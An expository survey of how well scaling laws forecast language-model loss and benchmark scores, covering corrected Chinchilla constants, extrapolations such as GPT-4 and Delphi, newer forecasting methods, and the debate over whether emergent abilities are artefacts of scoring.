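Unlike the original constants, the corrected ones agree with the rule of thumb. For Gopher's compute budget, they give a best model with about 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the same as Chinchilla.

The correction matters more to forecasts of loss as compute grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected formula gives 2.31, 2.03 and 1.91 for the three budgets in the table, while the published one gives 2.34, 2.01 and 1.85. The gap is largest at the third budget, where it reaches 0.06. At 10²⁶ FLOP the published formula gives 1.80, which is lower than the corrected formula can give at any amount of compute.

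For a forecast as far ahead as December 2028, knowing the floor is much more important than knowing the compute. With the published constants, the predicted loss for the 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run projected for that month is 1.73. The almost fourfold difference between the bottom and top of the compute range changes that figure by less than 0.01, whereas switching to the corrected constants changes it by 0.1.

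Developers now often choose not to use the best split, because it minimises only training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a smaller model trained for longer needs less compute each time someone uses it. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute, but would have needed about four times as much compute to run. The formula can estimate this trade-off, though 1,900 tokens per parameter is far outside the range in which Hoffmann's group trained most of its models.

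### How far the fits have extrapolated

The longest published extrapolation of loss for a leading model is still the one for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made its prediction shortly after the main run began and used none of that run's partial results. It measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the final loss landed on the curve. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest model in the fit used no more than 2 × 10²¹, less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Pythia model. OpenAI showed the match on a chart and called it highly accurate, without giving a figure for the error. (It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain coding problems.)

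Delphi is easier to check, because the Marin Community, which develops language models in the open, released the models. The group described Delphi in a May 2026 post on Open Athena's website, "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". It fitted the scaling law to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then used it to forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP. The group registered the forecast in advance, and the actual loss came within 0.2% of it, according to the notes published with one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

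The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle-physics data. A formula fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP predicted the loss of five later models, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

These percentages make the forecasts look better than they are, because most of the loss is a floor that more compute cannot lower. On the published Chinchilla curve, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.5 at 10²³ FLOP and a factor of two at 10²⁵. By the same conversion, Delphi's 0.2% error corresponds to about 9% of the compute, which is still very good.

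A careless fit does much worse on the same models. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from the 81 smaller ones. The Marin team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, and a standard Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs was off by 0.149. The best method used a general-purpose statistical model to predict and correct the Chinchilla formula's errors, and was off by 0.009 on average. Its errors still grew as the runs got larger, from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

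The choice of small models used for the fit matters as much as the choice of formula. *Skaling* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. Fitting the formula to a sparser, L-shaped selection of model sizes and data amounts quadrupled the error far outside the range. A rival formula did only slightly better than Chinchilla with the full set of runs, but its error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's with the sparse set.

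Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when quite different models fit the same data almost equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies it to scaling laws. Besiroglu's corrected fit also has this problem. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, because a larger B with a faster decline fits the data about as well as a smaller B with a slower one. Distinguishing them requires training a model well beyond the range of the data. A developer can guard against this problem by leaving the largest runs it can afford out of the fit, then checking that the fit predicts them.

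### What developers do with the fits

The most direct use of the formula is to plan a training run. A developer knows how many chips it has and for how long, and can use the formula to calculate how many parameters to give the model and how much text to collect. It needs to work these out in advance because it can usually afford to train its largest model only once. For the same reason, OpenAI could not tune GPT-4's training settings by trial and error at full size. It designed its methods to behave predictably at every scale so that it could tune the settings on small models.

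Developers also use scaling laws to compare training methods, including new ways of filtering data. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes this use. Developers train a series of small models with each method, plot both curves and measure how much extra compute the old method needs to match the new one. With an exponent of 0.15, cutting the part of the loss above the floor by 10% is equivalent to about doubling compute. Comparing only one pair of small models can be misleading, because a method that helps at 10¹⁹ FLOP may help less at 10²⁵. Comparing several sizes shows whether the gap narrows as compute grows.

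The start-up Magic used this kind of comparison to advertise its methods. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with downloadable weights, for about $0.5 million and a fiftieth of the compute. The company then spent about $4 million on a larger model. It estimated, by extrapolating another developer's scaling curve, that an equally good model would otherwise cost more than $100 million.

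A forecast also helps engineers spot faults. A large training run can go wrong without stopping, for example because of corrupted data or a programming error that makes each adjustment to the model slightly worse. The loss still falls, and without a forecast nobody would know that it should have fallen further. OpenAI checked GPT-4 against its predictions partly to gain confidence in the training. The forecast has to be precise to reveal such faults. If it could be wrong by 1%, a fault that wasted a third of the compute might go unnoticed.

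Finally, the curves have helped to justify spending. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, credited scaling laws with leading them to build much larger systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* that at some point "you have to just look at the scaling laws" and continue. On the published constants, though, a hundredfold increase in compute, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, lowers the loss by only 0.08.

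### Why loss is smooth

Loss is less noisy than a score on a short test because it is averaged over many more predictions. If the loss on individual tokens typically differs from the average by about 3, and the test text has ten million independent tokens, chance would move the average by only about 3/√10,000,000, or 0.001. The real figure is somewhat higher because neighbouring tokens are related. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets half of them right can easily gain or lose five points by luck.

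Loss also reflects partial progress. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69, even though its best guess is still wrong. A test scored only on the final answer would show no change.

Averaging also hides the sudden jumps in individual skills that Ganguli and colleagues described. For example, a slightly larger model might learn to carry digits in addition, which matters for one token in 10,000. If its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, its average loss falls by only 0.00025. Thousands of such steps at different scales add up to a smooth curve.

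It is still unclear why loss follows a power law rather than some other smooth, decreasing curve, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). The formula is an empirical regularity that has held over a wide range, so confidence in it should come mainly from its successful predictions.

Average loss can also fall steadily while losses on different kinds of text fall at different rates. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), researchers trained 255 models on three collections of text, at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute grew, the gaps between a model's losses on different kinds of text sometimes narrowed, sometimes widened and sometimes stayed the same. A developer who wants to predict a model's loss on legal contracts should therefore fit a curve to that loss rather than to the average.

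### What has to stay the same

Every forecast from a scaling law assumes that the large model will use the same data, architecture and training method as the small ones. Some settings can still change with scale, but the developer has to choose the rules for changing them before the small runs begin and follow those rules through the largest run. For example, Delphi's recipe includes a rule that lowers the learning rate for longer runs. For the largest run, that rule alone cut the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value.

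Changing the training data can move the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newer data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12, and using the newer methods had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. They judged the models by test scores, because losses are hard to compare fairly between models trained on different text.

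The Chinchilla formula can also be wrong when data is repeated, because it counts every token as new and was fitted to runs that never repeated text. If a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same text several times, D keeps rising and the formula keeps predicting improvement, but the model learns less from each pass and may eventually get worse. Fitting a formula that separates new tokens from repeated ones helps, but it requires small runs that also repeat data.

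The test text also has to stay the same, because E depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code is far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 but doesn't contradict it, because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

Because of these conditions, a scaling law predicts the loss of a specified model more reliably than the best loss that will be reached in a given year. A developer can keep its methods fixed for a few months within one project, but over several years it changes nearly all of them. OpenAI's losses, which began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, come from models built in many different ways. Raschka wrote that he would love to see these losses plotted against training compute. They are plotted only against dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from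 better methods.

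## From loss to test scores

A developer can often forecast a large model's average loss to within 1%, but customers judge a model by what it gets right. Average loss is only a rough guide to this because it covers text as varied as recipes, news reports and computer code, while a test may cover only school science. Forecasters therefore often start from a narrower loss, measured on the correct answers to the test's questions, and convert it to a test score.

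### The two-step method

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to forecast the score of Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and measured each one's loss on the correct answers. It fitted a straight line to those losses and used it to predict the loss at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used to train the large model. It then fitted an S-curve relating loss to accuracy and used it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.

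The forecast was slightly too low, though Meta showed the gap only on a chart and gave no number. That is a good result for a model with 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small models, but only the first step, from compute to loss, was extrapolated that far. Meta fitted the S-curve to its older Llama 2 models as well as the small ones. The largest Llama 2 model took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the curve had to extend only about 45-fold beyond it. Because the older models had different training data and split text into different tokens, Meta had to assume that a given loss on the right answers means the same accuracy in both generations. For this test, the assumption seems to have been close enough.

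An invented example shows how errors pass from the first step to the second. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing scores 25%, and the fitted S-curve is:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.8)))

L is the loss on the correct answers. If L is 0.9 at 10²² FLOP and falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute, the curve predicts an accuracy of 45% at 10²² FLOP and 80% at 10²⁴. If the loss at 10²⁴ turns out to be 0.75 instead of 0.7, accuracy is only 72%, eight points lower than predicted. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the same error of 0.05 in the loss lowers accuracy by two points, because the curve has flattened. The forecast is most sensitive to errors in the predicted loss in the middle of the curve, where the score rises fastest.

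### Why the right answer's probability is not enough

Schaeffer and colleagues found a deeper problem with the second step, in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On tests like these, the tester usually counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of having the model write one. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure.

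Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. It scores a point if the three wrong answers get 0.1 each, but not if one of them gets 0.4. The loss on the right answer is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, in both cases. If a larger version of a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.4, its loss falls from 1.6 to 1.2 even though it switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

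To see where predictability disappears, the researchers calculated how closely models' results on each question tracked training compute. When they measured results by the logarithm of the right answer's probability, about 90% of ARC Challenge questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Models also give some probability to words that are not among the options, so the researchers then divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. Only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each choice as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed much the same pattern.

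The Brier score, a smoother way of scoring, didn't fix this. It gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from a perfect answer, but it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the swings among wrong options don't cancel out, even over a thousand questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them has enough to beat the right answer. They also found that wrong options tend to become more probable along with right ones as compute grows, but very unevenly. At a given probability for the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

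The two-step method can still work, because the S-curve includes the typical effect of the wrong answers in the models used to fit it. The forecast holds as long as the wrong answers have a similar effect in the larger model. New training data could change that effect without changing the loss on the right answers. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

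### Going straight from compute to accuracy

For GPT-4's coding forecast, OpenAI left out the loss altogether. The test was HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python functions, and a problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of ln pass rate) = a·C⁻ᵏ

As with loss, taking the logarithm of the pass rate gives weak models credit for small gains. But zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts.

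The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. Its published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. It gave no figure for the error.

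This was a real forecast over a long range, and it is good evidence that some skills scale predictably. But it was narrow. It excluded the problems on which small models' results are least informative, and OpenAI did not publish a forecast of GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67%. OpenAI also noted that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, even when the average for its group improves.

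Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied nearly the same formula to twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale it so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If Q is 50% at 10²¹ FLOP and α is 0.2, then −ln Q is 0.69. Ten times the compute reduces that to 0.44, raising Q to 65%, and another tenfold increase brings Q to 76%. The formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right, so it has no equivalent of irreducible loss. The researchers also offer a version with a lower ceiling, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions.

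Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and forecast runs up to 6.7 times as large. The direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger misses to errors in the predicted loss, which pass into the S-curve and can be magnified there. In another of their comparisons, the direct formula missed by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

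A factor of 6.7 is only about 14 months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate of the largest training runs. The direct formula also needs small models that can already do some of the task, and the group excluded runs that scored within five points of chance. That may explain why the two-step method did better for Meta. Meta could use Llama 2 to fit the upper part of its S-curve, while Krajewski's two-step fits used only the small runs.

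### How often scores follow a regular trend

Even a good formula for predicting test scores from loss can fail on some tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

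Small changes in setup also altered the results. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their losses on a common text, and the choice of text affected the comparison. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, models trained on two web collections called C4 and RedPajama followed the same curve when the common text came from C4. When the common text was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the common text reversed which collection looked better.

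Lourie and colleagues then compared results from two research groups that had used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose steadily and the other's went up and down. The second group used fewer answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

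The 39% figure probably understates how many scores are predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so they classed some S-curves as irregular. They also used the loss on general text, whereas Meta had used the loss on the right answers. Chance may explain some of the irregularity too. On one of the 46 tasks, a set of 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test, guessing scores 25% on average. A model that guesses every answer will typically score about three points above or below that, which could hide a slow improvement.

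A developer can't assume that scores on a given task will change predictably with scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes one task where extrapolating the trend would have misled a forecaster. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past bet without being swayed by its outcome, had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### Fitting across many public models

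Most developers publish only a few sizes of each model, too few for a reliable curve, and training a new series is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled about 100 public models instead. They couldn't simply plot scores against compute, because some developers train much more capable models than others with the same compute.

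They therefore estimated each model's general ability from eight standard benchmarks. A statistical method called principal component analysis looks for the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. For 77 base models from 21 families, one combination captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Within a family, the first combination rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

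ability = θ·log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. An S-curve shared by all families then converts ability into a score on a new task.

The researchers fitted their curves to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested them on larger ones. The forecasts were much better than those from compute alone, including on some tasks where scores had seemed to jump. In May 2024 they registered their formulas publicly, and that September they checked them against 20 newer models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 450 times the cutoff compute, and the forecasts held up well.

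However, the new model's ability is estimated from its own benchmark scores, which exist only once it has been trained. Ruan and colleagues mostly showed how to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, which is useful when that test is expensive to run. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires θ and ν for its family, and a new family has no earlier results from which to estimate them.

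In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They gathered results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted an S-curve for each of six benchmarks, set so that 98% of models should score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition maths and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

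They then fitted the curves to one period's models and checked them on the next period's, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the 98% target. A curve drawn far too high would also pass this check, because 100% of models would fall below it, only two points off the target. A second measure, which penalises curves for being too high, was also steady on those four benchmarks.

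The maths curve kept moving up as training methods improved. The researchers estimate that the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. They estimate that the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and one of the four stable benchmarks, still rose from 15% to 52%, so small shifts over three months can add up to a large one over three years. Zhang and colleagues also checked their curves only at amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so their results provide little evidence about extrapolating to larger runs.

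### New methods in 2026

Three methods from 2026 are meant to get more information out of small or half-trained models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the score histories of 144 training runs, each with 66 tasks, and had it predict the last 80% of a new run from the first 20%. Its inputs are the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to thousands of individual words. They used the individual probabilities because averaging them into a single loss discards useful detail.

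The network's predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-curves, even though the S-curves used the true later losses, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. On model families unlike those in the training data, the S-curves' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones, while the network's errors grew less. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the actual scores contained 78%. It did poorly on some tasks. On BoolQ it missed by 5.3 points, hardly better than the 7.0 from always predicting the average score.

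In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model read expert solutions instead of answering questions. They record measures such as whether each word the expert wrote was among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict words in an expert's solution, and its predictions improve smoothly during training. The researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to forecast its scores on ten tasks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

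Results varied considerably around that average, and the new measure was best on only five of the ten tasks. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues made all these forecasts for a single model with 7 billion parameters, and they say nobody yet knows whether the method works for larger models.

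*Hinted Scaling Laws*, by van Adrichem and colleagues, uses small models' results to predict a large model's final score before the large run begins, which neither of the previous two methods can do. On hard tests, small models get almost everything wrong, so their scores provide no trend to extend. The researchers make the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence each word it writes. Delphi models trained with as little as 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K when shown half the words of the solution. Without hints, the series stayed near zero until 10²² FLOP.

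More help turned out to have much the same effect as more compute, so a single S-curve can describe both:

accuracy ≈ S(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)

S is an S-curve with adjustable upper and lower limits, and H is the amount of help. The researchers fit the equation to small models with many levels of help, then set H to zero to forecast a large model working alone. Using models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score to within three points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fit to models of up to 10²² FLOP.

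Across several model families and two harder tests, the method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method. It requires a worked solution to every problem. The average error of 3.3 points on GSM8K also required a suitable stronger model and several training runs at most sizes. With only the original run at each size, that error rose to 10.2 points.

The table compares the forecasts. The errors are in percentage points and come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

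| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error | Error of an alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, two-step | 3,800× | slightly low, no figure | none given |
| OpenAI, coding problems | at least 1,000× | small for most groups, no figure | none given |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | up to 6.7× | 1.5 | 4.4 (two-step) |
| Hu and colleagues | 5×, within one run | 2.0 | 3.6 (S-curve from loss) |
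| Patel and colleagues | 18×, within one run | 2.4 | 5.5 (S-curve from compute) |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | 1,000× | under 3 | 13 (S-curve from compute) |

### The most predictable scores

Averages over many tasks are the safest scores to forecast. If a forecaster misses by 4 points on each of 17 tasks, and the misses are independent, the average will be off by about 4/√17, or one point. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* could report reliable scaling because it forecasts an average over 17 tasks.

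*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) estimates CORE, a combined score on which guessing counts as zero. It makes a separate two-step forecast for each of 17 tasks, averages them and scales the result. For a model of 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP left out of the fit, the forecast was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. Repeating the test with different random choices typically moved the score by 0.0015, so the forecast error was about twice the noise.

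Averaging scores across tasks can't remove an error that the tasks share. If a developer finds a better way to train models in maths, its model will beat the forecast on every maths test, so the training method has to stay fixed, as it does for forecasts of loss. The small models also have to score above chance, unless the forecaster can use worked solutions or outside models to compensate. Under those conditions, a developer can reasonably hope to forecast an average score to within a few points before paying for the full run. It is harder for an outsider to forecast the best score on one difficult test in 2028, because there is only one task, public models may still score near zero on it, and developers haven't yet decided how to train the model that will get that score.

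## Why some skills appear suddenly

When every existing model scores near zero on a test, or no better than chance, a forecaster has no trend to extend. On some tests, scores stayed at that level while training compute grew a hundredfold, then rose sharply. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are sudden changes in the models' abilities or result from how people score them, and the answer affects how far ahead forecasters could predict them.

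### The catalogue of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper lists dozens of examples and the training compute at which each first appeared. The table gives a selection.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
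| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on questions that invite false answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
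| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds depend on the model as well as the skill. Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³ FLOP of training before it could do the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed after 2 × 10²². Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower many of the thresholds.

Techniques for using models can also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem did not help models trained with less than about 10²³ FLOP. A developer who had tried this only on small models would have had good reason to drop it, yet it later became the basis of reasoning models.

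The last row of the table shows a forecast that went wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings. Its developers suggested that its architecture might be to blame and proposed training a model of similar size with a different one. Google then trained PaLM with the same basic architecture and about eight times the compute, and PaLM did better than chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

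In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. (Schaeffer was also the lead author of the later work on wrong answer options.) Suppose an answer is 50 tokens long and a single wrong token loses the mark. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then:

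chance of a fully correct answer = p⁵⁰

| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens in 50 | 5-token answer fully correct | 50-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 99.5% | 95% |

Between 0.90 and 0.99, the model goes from five mistakes per answer to one mistake in every two answers. Nothing unusual happens to it along the way, but its score rises from 0.5% to 61%. On a test of 100 questions, the model at 0.90 would more likely than not score zero, so the skill would seem to appear suddenly as the model improved.

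The same calculation connects the jump to the scaling law. If L is the average loss on the answer's tokens, the chance of getting all 50 right is e^(−50L), so as the loss falls smoothly along a power law, the score stays flat and then rises sharply. Real mistakes are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the published curves have roughly this shape.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on the four-digit sums showed the familiar jump as the models got larger. The researchers then counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each of the same outputs, and by that measure the models improved steadily with size. The smallest model had scored zero on the sums because the test had too few questions to detect its low accuracy.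 When the researchers added many more questions, even that model got more sums right than chance would explain.

Many of the claimed examples of sudden jumps came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims there relied on one of two measures: whether the output matched the answer exactly, or whether the right option in a multiple-choice question had the highest probability. That figure partly reflects how often researchers used those two measures, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the measures caused the jumps. But many of the tasks were also scored in other ways, and jumps rarely appeared in those scores.

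Perhaps the most convincing experiment in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used images instead of language. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, a skill in which nobody had reported a jump, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose suddenly, as if the networks had gained a new ability. The choice of score can therefore produce a jump by itself, but the paper explicitly leaves open that some emergent abilities are real.

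Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is true for someone who needs the sum, but a forecaster can still use partial credit if it gives early warning of when models will start answering correctly.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two exams on which the jump remained even under a smooth measure. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. For the three main models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, they repeated the tests throughout training and plotted each score against the model's pretraining loss at that point.

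Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the GSM8K maths problems in both languages, all three models scored no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Their scores then climbed gradually, but extrapolating from the earlier scores could not have predicted when the climb would begin, because nothing in the flat part of the curve indicates where it will end.

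For the two exams, the researchers then replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The curve still bent at about 2.2. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved before the threshold, but only because the models became less confident in their wrong answers. Giving 25% to each of four options produces a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and no model short of the threshold did better than that.

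This complicates one result in *Mirage*, which found that LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score and presented this as evidence that the original metric had caused them. Some of the smooth improvement in Brier score may have come from the same decline in misplaced confidence.

Other groups have found that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when scoring models by probability. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) found that a smooth score removed the jump on a set of questions in Persian but left a sharp rise on MMLU and on arithmetic. Scoring probably explains a large share of the jumps in the original catalogue, especially on tasks with long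 exact answers, but not all of them.

Because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, the threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's model. Du and colleagues also had to train models that crossed the threshold to find it. A developer that keeps its data fixed could use a known threshold to work out how much compute its next model needs for a skill, but only if one of its models already has that skill.

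### Skills learned one at a time

A smooth loss curve could be made of jumps. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A unit might be a fact or a small procedure. Some units help predict far more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the units are ranked by how often they help, the k-th one helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

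Suppose each unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. Once a model has learned the first n units, the loss it could still remove depends on the total frequency of the units it lacks, and that total is proportional to n^−α. If every unit also takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the model's size N, and:

L(N) − E ∝ N^−α

This is the size penalty from the Chinchilla formula, so the theory offers a reason for the power law.

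The researchers built an artificial problem with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each, a small network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros had an even or odd sum. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law.

The theory fits real text less well. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss of Pythia models on individual tokens, the loss on a few tokens fell in a single drop, but on most it fell at several model sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several units. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any gradual curve.

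Later work supports parts of the theory. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Michaud's group had assumed that subtasks follow a power-law distribution. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives this distribution from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the units gradually and in parallel, not one after another.

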